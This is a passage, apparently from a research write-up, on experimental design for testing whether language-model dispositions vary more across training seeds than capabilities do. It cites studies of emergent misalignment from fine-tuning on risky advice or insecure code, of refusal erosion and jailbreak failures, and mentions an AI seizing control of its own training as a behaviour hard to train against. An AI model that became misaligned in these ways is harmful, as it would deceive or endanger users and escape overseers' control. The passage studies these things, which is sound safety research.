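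The untrained behaviors also have to be about equally far from training. Jordan's networks varied more than three times as much on sketches as on photographs, although both sets were new to them. If the team tested multiplication in words but honesty in a scenario where the assistant runs a nuclear submarine, the honesty test would be further from training, and the second column would again be an unfair comparison.

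Suppose the team has removed measurement noise and put all the scores on a common scale. These are some of the between-run spreads it might find, in arbitrary units:

| Result | Trained capability | Untrained capability | Trained disposition | Untrained disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In result A, sensitivity depends only on how directly a behavior was trained. Dispositions would seem more sensitive in practice only because developers train fewer of them directly. Result B supports the strong form of the claim, since dispositions vary twice as much at both levels of training. In result C, capabilities carry over reliably to new material and dispositions do not, so developers could make a disposition more stable by training it directly but couldn't rely on it to carry over to new material. Result D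 contradicts the claim for untrained behaviors. It could occur if pretraining firmly sets a model's character and later training rarely changes it.

Result D is plausible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each training step is, and looked for runs that had learned the advice equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere. They found no meaningful differences, and the small gaps shrank as they collected more answers. The training data seems to have largely determined a disposition it didn't directly train. This is only one model and one dataset, though, and changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

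The trained-disposition cell has the least evidence. The three Greek-reasoning fine-tunes belong there, but all three were at the 100% ceiling. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give average rates for both disposition cells in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They had models read documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned them on worked examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, followed those five fully. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not read about the charter. Direct training clearly raised the average, but we can't tell from these averages whether it also made the runs more alike.

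### Measuring directness

"Directly trained" is a matter of degree, and an experimenter can measure it in at least three ways.

The simplest way to measure how directly training shaped a behavior is to count the share of training examples that involve it. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and practice questions for MMLU. With 5% practice questions, nearly all the copies scored close to 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some had learned the format and others had not. Above 20%, all 80 had learned it. The copies therefore differed most at an intermediate share of practice questions. A comparison that only labels behaviors "trained" or "untrained" could miss this, so it is better to match capabilities and dispositions on the share itself.

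A plain count can still mislead, because many examples that involve a behavior don't favor it over the alternatives. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, all 8,192 fine-tuning examples showed an assistant choosing a ship, and the charter and the highest profit always led to the same choice. After this fine-tuning, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. A more useful measure is therefore the share of examples in which the behavior and its main rival would lead to different responses, which was zero in the first dataset and 2% in the second.

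The variety of the training data also matters. Qin and colleagues found that models settled on a general rule more reliably when their data contained many different sentence structures. When Ginjala and colleagues trained on the same recordings three times instead of once, their main fairness measure varied slightly more, though they used only four seeds. It is therefore safer to count distinct examples than repeated passes over the same ones.

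In reinforcement learning there may be no examples to count, so the experimenter should check whether the reward scored the behavior. One way is to write pairs of responses that differ only in the behavior and compare their rewards. If a correct product gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, while correcting a user gets 0.61 and agreeing gets 0.60, training shaped multiplication much more directly than correcting users. The experimenter should compare each gap with how much rewards usually vary between responses to the same prompt. This check can miss behaviors that training reinforced by accident, such as British spelling that happened to accompany correct answers, so the experimenter should also look for features that correlated with high reward in the responses the model produced during training.

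The third measure is held-out loss, meaning how badly a model predicts examples that developers kept out of training. The experimenter should write new examples of each behavior, measure the loss on them before and after training, and treat a large drop as a sign of direct training. Loss on ordinary text is not a substitute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 copies, while the loss on MMLU questions could split into separate groups. For a disposition, the examples should come in pairs, such as one reply that corrects the user and one that agrees, because a model can get better at predicting both without favoring either. The experimenter should match behaviors on the average drop across runs. Matching on how much the drop varies between runs would remove the differences that the experiment is meant to measure.

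These measures won't always agree, and none of them transfers well from one training method to another. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on the ambiguous ship assignments, reading about the charter raised the rate at which the model followed it by 34 points. When they used reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment, without letting the model reason first, the increase was only 8 points. All four cells should therefore come from the same training procedure.

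### Total and matched differences

Someone who believes the claim may object that matching removes the effect it describes. The usual explanation for why dispositions vary is that rewards determine skills but not character. If that is right, dispositions are sensitive because training shapes them less directly, and an experimenter who holds directness constant will find a small difference and wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

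The objection is a good one, and the answer is to report two numbers. The total difference compares capabilities and dispositions as developers actually train them. The matched difference compares them at equal directness. Let c₁ and c₂ be the spreads of trained and untrained capabilities, and d₁ and d₂ the same for dispositions. If developers directly train a share p of capabilities and a share q of dispositions, then

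total difference = [q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₂] − [p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂].

Rearranging splits it into two parts:

total difference = [p(d₁ − c₁) + (1 − p)(d₂ − c₂)] + (p − q)(d₂ − d₁).

The expression in brackets is the matched difference, and the last term is the part of the total difference due to developers training fewer dispositions directly. Suppose developers directly train 80% of capabilities and 20% of dispositions. In result A, the average spread is 1.6 for capabilities and 3.4 for dispositions. The total difference is therefore 1.8, and the matched difference is zero. In result B, the total difference is 5.2 and the matched difference is 1.6.

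That split depends on which mix of trained and untrained behaviors is used to weight the matched difference. The formula uses the capabilities' mix. With the dispositions' mix, the matched difference in result B is 3.4, because more of the weight falls on untrained behaviors, where the gap is larger. Neither mix is more correct, so it is best to report the two columns separately as well.

A company deciding whether to repeat its disposition tests after retraining a model needs the total difference. In result A it should repeat them, even though there is nothing special about dispositions. A company deciding whether to train more dispositions directly needs the separate columns and the matched difference, which show how much steadier direct training makes a disposition and whether a gap between dispositions and capabilities would remain. The total difference would shrink toward the matched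 difference if developers began training character as thoroughly as they train mathematics.

However, the objection doesn't justify imbalances that come from testers rather than from training. If a tester takes capability questions from well-known exams and makes up bizarre scenarios for dispositions, the tests will differ in familiarity even if developers trained both kinds of behavior equally. That difference in familiarity shouldn't count even toward the total difference. A tester can avoid it by drawing both kinds of test from situations that users put the model in, including unfamiliar tasks that require skill and ordinary conversations that reveal character.

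Adjusting for a related variable can affect two similar measures very differently. Ginjala and colleagues studied how unequally their speech models served different groups of speakers, and measured how much of the variance between seeds remained after accounting for each model's overall error rate. For a measure based on accents, only 4% remained, so seeds that seemed less fair were mostly just less accurate. For a measure based on ethnicity, 81% remained, a difference that no one could have predicted from the unadjusted figures alone.

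For some dispositions, no matched comparison is possible. Developers can't easily show a model how to behave when it has a real chance to take control of its own training, and staging the situation convincingly would make it familiar to the model. Baines and colleagues point out that the more ambitious hopes for alignment training depend on behaviors that developers cannot demonstrate. The trained-disposition cell will therefore mostly contain milder habits such as flattery and refusal, and a small difference in a matched comparison of those habits would be weak evidence about the dispositions that worry safety researchers most.

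## Applying the same training changes to both

In the flawed comparison between a personality test and an exam, the personality scores came from models trained with different RL seeds, while the exam scores came from models that differed only in the order of their fine-tuning data. Better-matched behaviors would not have fixed this. The main rule is therefore to score both behaviors on the same checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters), so that any accident of training can affect both scores.

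*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports accuracy and habits from the same runs, so unequal training changes can't explain why some varied more than others. Across its three seeds, accuracy ranged over 7.7 percentage points, while the models kept reasoning in Greek and at a similar length, between 132 and 152 words. On these measures, capability varied more than disposition. But another habit, failing to write the answer on the line the prompt asked for, ranged from 3% to 41%, so the result of the comparison still depends on which habit is measured.

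### New seeds

A seed perturbation changes only the random choices in training and keeps the data, the model's design and the training settings fixed. The kinds of random choices depend on the stage of training.

| Stage | What a new seed changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | initial parameters and order of the text | the text and all later training |
| Fine-tuning in post-training | order of the examples | the pretrained checkpoint and the examples |
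| Reinforcement learning | order of the prompts, the responses the model samples and so the rewards it gets | the starting checkpoint, the prompts and the reward rule |

Changes of random seed can't be ranked by size, since seed 8 is no further from seed 7 than seed 9,000 is. But an experimenter can choose when the runs separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this by training a network up to some point, copying it, and adding a tiny random change to one copy. They then finished training both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. To compare the finished networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other and checked whether the loss (the error that training reduces) rose along the way. A large rise, called a barrier, means that the two copies reached different solutions.

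In a small image classifier, changing a single parameter at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial parameters to produce any barrier. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, but more pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable under fine-tuning.

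Barriers describe only parameters, so two networks with a barrier between them might still flatter users equally often. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also examined outputs. They nudged the parameters of a 77-million-parameter language model by about one part in 100,000 and continued training on identical data. A nudge at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense, although accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0%. The same nudge at step 4,000 changed none. With other seeds, the sensitive point came at step 1,500 or step 3,500, so an experimenter can't pick one step in advance and assume it is typical.

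The same experiment shows how a seed can seem to affect dispositions more than capabilities. A thousand steps after a nudge at the sensitive point, 87% of the multiple-choice answers were unchanged, but none of the longer texts the model wrote were identical, because one different word early in a text changes the context for every word after it. If the capability test is multiple choice and the disposition test uses free responses, a small perturbation will change few of the capability answers but all of the free responses, though the new responses may express the same disposition.

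In RL, the reward can bias the comparison. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, rewarded two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using three seeds for each version. The standard deviation of final accuracy across seeds was 0.2 points in one version and 0.5 in the other. Both versions also became less willing to refuse harmful requests, and the size of that drop varied more, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3 points.

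On the same checkpoints, refusal varied about 14 times as much as arithmetic in one version and 7 times as much in the other. However, the reward scored only arithmetic, so this compares a trained capability with an untrained disposition. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different arithmetic puzzle, the ratio was only 2 in both versions, but three seeds are too few to tell these ratios apart.

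They also trained both versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses and here targeted neither refusal nor exam questions. The loss of refusal had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the first version and 0.1 in the second. For the average of four exams, the figures were 0.1 and 0.2. Refusal therefore varied more than exam performance in the first version and less in the second. Even this comparison is flawed, because a capability that a model lacks can't vary much, and the models scored about 25% on one exam, MMLU, which is what guessing among four options would give.

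RL can also make capabilities sensitive to the seed. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses RL to adjust an image that accompanies the prompt. On one test of skill, its accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% across three seeds, while two more conventional methods each varied by no more than 1.6 points. On a set of school maths problems, the RL method's accuracy varied by no more than three points across three seeds. The training method matters for dispositions too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that DPO generally made its results less sensitive to the seed.

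Pilot experiments on small models can give a misleading estimate of how much a larger model's results will vary between seeds, and therefore of how many runs are needed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used RL to teach models programming. Across three seeds, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The error in the estimate may also differ between capabilities and dispositions.

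### Nested and crossed designs

A model has a pretraining seed and a post-training seed, and an experimenter usually wants to know how much each contributes. In a nested design, each pretrained model gets its own set of post-training runs, like the branches of a tree:

- pretraining run 1 → post-training runs A and B
- pretraining run 2 → post-training runs C and D
- pretraining run 3 → post-training runs E and F

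Differences between A and B can only come from post-training. Differences between the averages of the three branches come mostly from pretraining, but each average still contains some post-training variation, which the experimenter has to subtract.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this structure to study refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. They then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time. All 150 resulting models answered the same prompts.

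The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in their average rate of failing to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%), so their order is uncertain.

A nested design also shows where extra runs are worth the money. With n pretraining runs and m post-training runs on each, the average score for a recipe has variance

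σ²(pretraining)/n + σ²(post-training)/(nm).

A single model in this study typically lay 3.44 points from its recipe's average, which corresponds to a variance of 11.8. Dividing that variance in the ratio 32 to 19 attributes roughly 7.4 to the pretraining run and 4.4 to the post-training seed. One post-training run on each of three pretraining runs reduces the error to √(7.4/3 + 4.4/3), or about 2.0 points. Three post-training runs on a single pretraining run reduce it only to √(7.4 + 4.4/3), or about 3.0 points. Many studies choose the second option, which needs much less compute, but adding post-training runs doesn't reduce the 7.4 of variance from the pretraining run.

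Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different prompts, so Chang and colleagues also correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise of sampling only 20 responses to each. The correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in their post-training seed, 0.811 with a new pretraining seed, and 0.779 with both a new pretraining seed and a different recipe. The data strongly affected how often a model refused, but changed which prompts it refused only slightly beyond the effect of a new pretraining run.

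They then repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The new models' correlation with the old ones was 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for a new seed with the same recipe. It would have been nearly perfect if the seed determined the outcome. But the seed does not control the tiny variations in a graphics chip's arithmetic, and Kwok and colleagues had shown that a tiny early change can have large effects. Rerunning pretraining with the same seed is therefore close to using a new seed, so an experimenter who wants to hold pretraining fixed must start from the saved checkpoint.

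The study has no matched capability arm, so it can't show whether exam answers would vary less across these 150 models. The models are public, so another team could give them exams. Other work on capabilities gives no clear basis for predicting the result. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models from seven pretraining runs with 14 seeds each and attributed 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalized to the pretraining seed. But according to Chang and colleagues' summary, earlier studies of BERT found that changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement in ordinary task predictions than changing the pretraining seed.

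In a crossed design, every option for one choice meets every option for the other:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Data order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters 1 | model | model | model |
| Initial parameters 2 | model | model | model |
| Initial parameters 3 | model | model | model |

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) arranged its runs in a grid, with one row for each set of starting values in BERT's final layer and one column for each order of the training examples. If a whole row does well, its starting values are good regardless of the order, whereas good results in scattered cells mean that only particular combinations work.

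*Pretraining Representation Lottery* found the scattered pattern in pretraining. It trained 100 models, pairing the initial parameters from each of ten seeds with the data order from each. A seed's original performance did not predict how well its initial parameters would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial parameters. This suggests that the combination matters, but each combination was trained only once, and Chang and colleagues' reruns suggest that the same combination could come out quite differently a second time. Training at least some combinations twice would show how much of the pattern is due to the combination rather than to variation between runs. The same design works for other pairs of choices, such as data draws and seeds.

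### Different subsets of the data

To vary the data subset, the experimenter replaces some of the training examples and keeps the seed and settings fixed. The size of the change is the share of examples replaced. If the new subset is shuffled, every example moves to a new position even with the same seed, so the runs differ in order as well as content. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the retained examples in their original positions and putting the replacements in the gaps.

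The position of data in training can have a large effect on refusal. Lu and colleagues trained a partly pretrained model on two blocks of text, one about safety and one from the web, in either order. After identical post-training, refusal on three tests fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the models trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in those trained on it first. Ordinary shuffling spreads each topic across the whole of training, so a new data order would rarely have so large an effect, but a subset concentrated at one point in training could.

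Training each run on a random subset of the data usually varies the amount of disposition training proportionally more than the amount of capability training, because developers usually have fewer examples of the dispositions they care about. Suppose a post-training dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 40,000 are about mathematics and 400 are about honesty, and each run uses a random 90%. On average, a run keeps 36,000 mathematics examples, with a standard deviation of about 46, and 360 honesty examples, with a standard deviation of about 6. The amount of mathematics training therefore varies by about 0.13% between runs and the amount of honesty training by about 1.7%, thirteen times as much. Dropping exactly a tenth of each category removes this imbalance.

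Subsets that differ in topic need even more care. In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues made six versions of a model by changing only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of one). Each version ended on a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests. After the first stage of post-training, the versions scored within about one point of each other on refusal, exams and following instructions. All six then went through the same DPO training. The refusal score fell by 32.2 points for the version that had ended on web text and by 24.0 points for the one that had ended on safety text. On the four exams, those two versions averaged 41.1% and 40.2%.

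Changing the text shifted a disposition by eight points and a capability by one. Because the text was about safety, a fair test of the claim would also compare the web version with the mathematics version on a mathematics exam, but none of the four exams was devoted to mathematics. The experiment is better evidence for scoring both behaviors after every stage of training, because someone who had tested the models before DPO would have concluded that the last 500 million tokens didn't matter.

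It also shows why the size of a change should be measured as a share of training rather than a number of tokens. When the 500 million tokens made up 1.02% of the model's training history, the safety text preserved 9.1 more points of refusal than web text did. The difference was 3.0 points at 0.099% and about half a point at 0.0125%.

### Small fine-tunes and their counterparts

A fine-tune adds a short period of training on a new dataset. The dataset changes while the starting checkpoint, number of steps and settings stay fixed. Even a harmless dataset can alter a disposition. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each pairing. They used versions of both datasets that contained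 no safety-related questions, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

Every combination made the models more harmful, and the seed affected how much. The range was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the share of fulfilled requests ran from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Part of that range comes from randomness in sampling the responses. Fraser and colleagues did not measure any capability, so the nine-point range in harmfulness can't be compared with a range in capability.

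Their most useful contribution to a comparison is a control in which they had Llama answer the questions in both datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with the datasets' original answers, and in one case it fell at first. This control separates the effect of new content from the effect of running the training procedure again. Any fine-tuning experiment can include such a run as a baseline, scored for both capabilities and dispositions.

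Many fine-tunes aim at one kind of behavior. A dataset of dishonest answers will obviously change honesty more than algebra, and a dataset of algebra will do the opposite. Hence a second rule: a fine-tune aimed at one kind of behavior needs a counterpart of equal size aimed at the other. Suppose an experimenter runs both and finds these changes, on a common scale:

| | Change in honesty | Change in algebra |
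|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on honesty | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tune on algebra | 2 | 9 |

With only the first row, honesty seems 12 times as sensitive as algebra. With both rows, the fair comparisons are 12 against 9 for the behavior each dataset targeted and 2 against 1 for the behavior it didn't. Dispositions still change more, but the gap is much smaller.

The counterparts in most existing studies don't allow a comparison between dispositions and capabilities. Domingues and colleagues, for example, trained controls on harmless answers, which showed that the harmful answers, not the prompts alone, caused the misalignment. But both sets of answers bear on dispositions, so the comparison would also need a third dataset that targets a skill.

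Two fine-tuning runs can be equal in size by one measure but not by another. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 question-and-answer pairs each from Dolly and Alpaca, but Dolly's texts are longer, so its sample contained about twice as much text. As a result, fine-tuning a commercial model cost $37.95 on the Dolly data and $17.42 on the Alpaca data.

Answer length can even create an apparent finding about dispositions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment by training a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples reversed this, and a further round of risky advice had no effect. The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, further risky advice could misalign the model again.

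Emergent misalignment still appeared in this check, but the quick and lasting recovery largely disappeared. Someone could easily have mistaken that recovery for evidence of how firmly models hold good dispositions. Answer lengths are even more likely to differ when one dataset targets a capability, since an algebra answer may be one line and a piece of advice several paragraphs. The experimenter should match the length of the answers as well as their number.

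Matching the text still doesn't guarantee that a model learns both datasets equally well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, saving checkpoints along the way, and compared each with a counterpart fine-tuned on secure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment showed. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had reached at least that level by step 8 of 40 with both seeds. An experimenter who stopped there would find a large change in a skill and none in dispositions, but would find a large change in both by continuing to step 40.

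They also report that two of the twelve models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. The disagreement between seeds in those three models is partly due to the cutoff for statistical significance. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse than its counterpart with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, on a ten-point scale, but only the larger difference counted as misalignment.

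Zhang and colleagues offer a better measure of a fine-tune's size than the number of steps. In most of their fine-tunes, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so two fine-tunes are more nearly equal if the model has learned both datasets to the same degree. Raw losses aren't comparable, because advice is harder to predict word for word than arithmetic. The experimenter can instead compare checkpoints where each loss has completed the same fraction of its total fall in a long fine-tune, and repeat this at other fractions. If the loss on advice falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and the loss on arithmetic from 0.9 to 0.1, the halfway checkpoints are those with losses of 1.6 and 0.5.

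Fine-tuning sometimes hardly changes a model. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the share of misaligned responses from Qwen3.8-27B went from 0.135 to 0.137, averaged over all thirteen harmful datasets. The model may be robust, or the same settings may have perturbed it much less than the other models. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and because of this model's unusual design, those parameters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

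To guard against this, the experimenter can measure how much each perturbation changed the model's predictions on ordinary text that neither test uses. Liu and colleagues found that two models disagreed about the most likely next word about 27% of the time after a perturbation at the sensitive point in training, and 1 to 1.5% of the time after one at the stable point. If neither a capability nor a disposition changes after a perturbation at the stable point, the most likely explanation is that the perturbation was too small to test the claim.

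## Scoring both at the same level of detail

Even when an experimenter tests the same checkpoints for both behaviors, scoring them differently can make either one look more sensitive. A graded score registers slight changes that a yes-or-no score misses. An average over many prompts hides changes that show up on individual prompts, and a judge usually makes more mistakes than an answer key. For a fair comparison, the two tests have to match in all three respects.

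### How thresholds distort differences

The best-known argument about thresholds comes from a debate over emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the answer has L tokens and the tester accepts only a perfect match, then, treating the tokens as independent,

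accuracy ≈ p^L.

As models grow, the probability p of getting each token right can rise smoothly while accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. If we instead count the wrong tokens in an answer of L tokens, the result is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

The prediction held for GPT-3 models of increasing size. They seemed to gain the ability to add four-digit numbers suddenly under exact matching, but the improvement was gradual when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the edits needed to correct the same outputs. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, which were exact match and a rule that gives credit when the correct option gets the highest probability. The team also deliberately made a smooth improvement in image networks' ability to reproduce pictures look sudden,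 by counting only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

The argument compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to runs that differ only in seed. Suppose one run gets 95% of tokens right and another gets 96%. On one-token answers, their accuracies differ by one point. On 20-token answers, their exact-match accuracies are 36% and 44%, eight points apart. On 100-token answers, both score below 2% and differ by about one point again. The spread between runs on this capability therefore depends heavily on answer length.

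Critics replied that some jumps still appear under graded scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained more than 30 models and compared them by their pretraining loss. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a graded score, started rising at the same point. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, also started improving there, although it had changed somewhat before.

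Zhao and colleagues found that graded scoring didn't remove the split between seeds either. In their addition experiment, they replaced exact matching with the loss on each answer's worst token, since one wrong token spoils an exact match. The runs still fell into two groups. Their losses on MMLU questions also split, and with 10% practice questions a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

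Schaeffer and colleagues never said real jumps were impossible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. An experimenter should therefore use graded scores where possible and still plot every run. If the runs form two groups, their standard deviation mostly reflects how far apart the groups are and how evenly the runs divide between them.

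Thresholds distort measurements of dispositions in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a yes-or-no score as the chance that an underlying graded score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the amount of flattery in a model's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge labels a response as flattery when the amount exceeds a cutoff. One training run produces a model whose average is 0.2 below the typical run's, and another produces a model whose average is 0.2 above it.

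| Cutoff | Typical run | Lower run | Higher run | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle (0) | 50% | 42% | 58% | 16 points | 1.4 |
| Far out (2.33) | 1% | 0.57% | 1.66% | 1.1 points | 2.9 |

The underlying difference between the runs is the same in both rows. In percentage points, it looks about fifteen times as large at the middle cutoff, but as a ratio it looks larger at the far one. If an exam has a middle cutoff and the disposition is rare, the disposition will seem steadier than the exam when the experimenter subtracts the rates and less steady when the experimenter divides them. Log-odds, which stretch changes near 0% and 100%, correct much of this distortion but not all of it. It is better to score the underlying amount directly or, if that isn't possible, to choose cutoffs that give the two behaviors similar base rates.

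### Signal-to-noise ratios

In one experiment, a graded score varied much less across seeds, relative to its mean, than a yes-or-no score did. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their initial parameters. The models solved an average of 11.9% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, was therefore 6.8. The ratio was 124 when the team used a graded score, the models' loss on the correct solutions.

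For the same ten models, the ratio of mean to standard deviation in programming skill was 18 times as high under the graded score. This doesn't mean the skill was 18 times as steady, because the ratio also depends on how far the scores are from zero. Adding 100 to every model's score would raise the ratio without making the models any easier to tell apart. The ratio is even odder for a loss, where zero is a perfect result, because it would fall if all the models improved and their spread stayed the same.

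MMLU shows how misleading this can be. The ten models averaged 25.9%, when guessing would give 25%, yet Madaan and colleagues report a ratio of 52 for accuracy and 348 for the graded score, which used the probabilities of the answer options. Subtracting the guessing rate from both means lowers the ratios to about 1.7 and 1.5. The graded score's advantage disappears because neither score measured much knowledge.

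*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a more informative ratio. It takes the difference between the best and worst scores in a set of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, and divides it by how much a single model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Both quantities are first divided by the average score, so the units cancel and adding a constant to every score makes little difference. (The reference spread, a yardstick for putting two behaviors on one scale, also uses the spread among deliberately different models.) Graded scoring still did much better, raising the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

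Graded scores are therefore usually worth having, but only if the experimenter uses them for both behaviors. If the disposition test gives only yes-or-no labels, the experimenter should score the capability as right or wrong too, even though a graded score is available.

### Averages and single prompts

Two fine-tunes can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on thirteen tasks with five seeds each. They measured both the standard deviation of accuracy and how often two runs gave the same answer. Two of the tasks have only two possible answers:

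| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Questions on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5.2% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 points | 20.9% |

When two runs disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The runs can therefore disagree and still have the same average accuracy, if each is right on half of the disagreements. On BoolQ, that would mean only the first run is right on about 2.6% of questions and only the second is right on another 2.6%.

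The disagreement on BoolQ is about 22 times the standard deviation, although both numbers describe the same skill in the same five runs. An experimenter who compared changes in refusal on individual prompts with changes in average exam accuracy could therefore find a gap that large even if refusal were no more sensitive than exam answers. For example, the per-prompt correlations in refusal that Chang and colleagues calculated need to be compared with correlations calculated from individual exam questions.

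Disagreement also depends on the base rate, so matching the level of detail is not quite enough. Two unrelated models that each refuse half of all prompts will disagree on about half of them, but if each refuses 5%, they can disagree on 10% at most. One solution is to compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected between unrelated runs with the same rates, which is 2p(1 − p) when both have rate p. For BoolQ, the expected disagreement is about 25%, and the observed disagreement is a fifth of that. For WiC, the expected disagreement is about 43%, and the observed disagreement is nearly half of that.

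RoBERTa also gives the same answer every time, whereas a chat model may not. If a chat model refuses a prompt half the time, two of its responses to that prompt will disagree half the time. To find out how much of the disagreement between models comes from training, the experimenter needs a baseline of how often two sets of responses from the same model disagree.

Reporting both levels for both behaviors is usually worthwhile because the two levels have different uses. A company needs the average to know how often its next model will flatter users. If it has tested a model on a handful of dangerous requests and wants to know whether the results will hold after retraining, it needs the disagreement on single prompts.

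### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss flattery that is there or flag flattery that isn't. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the behavior's true rate is θ, the judge reports

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

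The last term is the same for every run, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one run's rate from another's. This leaves the true difference multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has J = 0.75. If two runs flatter users in 10% and 30% of responses, this judge will flag 12.5% and 27.5%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. The spread between runs would also shrink by a quarter, leaving aside the extra noise from individual mistakes. If the judge's error rates are the same for every run and the exam has a nearly perfect answer key, the comparison will understate how much the disposition varies relative to the capability, which makes it harder to show that dispositions are more sensitive.

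Answer keys are not always perfect either. A program that looks for "0.5" may reject "one half," which lowers the sensitivity of the capability score in the same way. The experimenter should measure J for both tests by having people check a sample of the labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate and dividing the result by J, a correction epidemiologists have used since 1978. In the example, (12.5% − 5%)/0.75 gives the true 10%. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the estimates, so the correction becomes unreliable when J is small.

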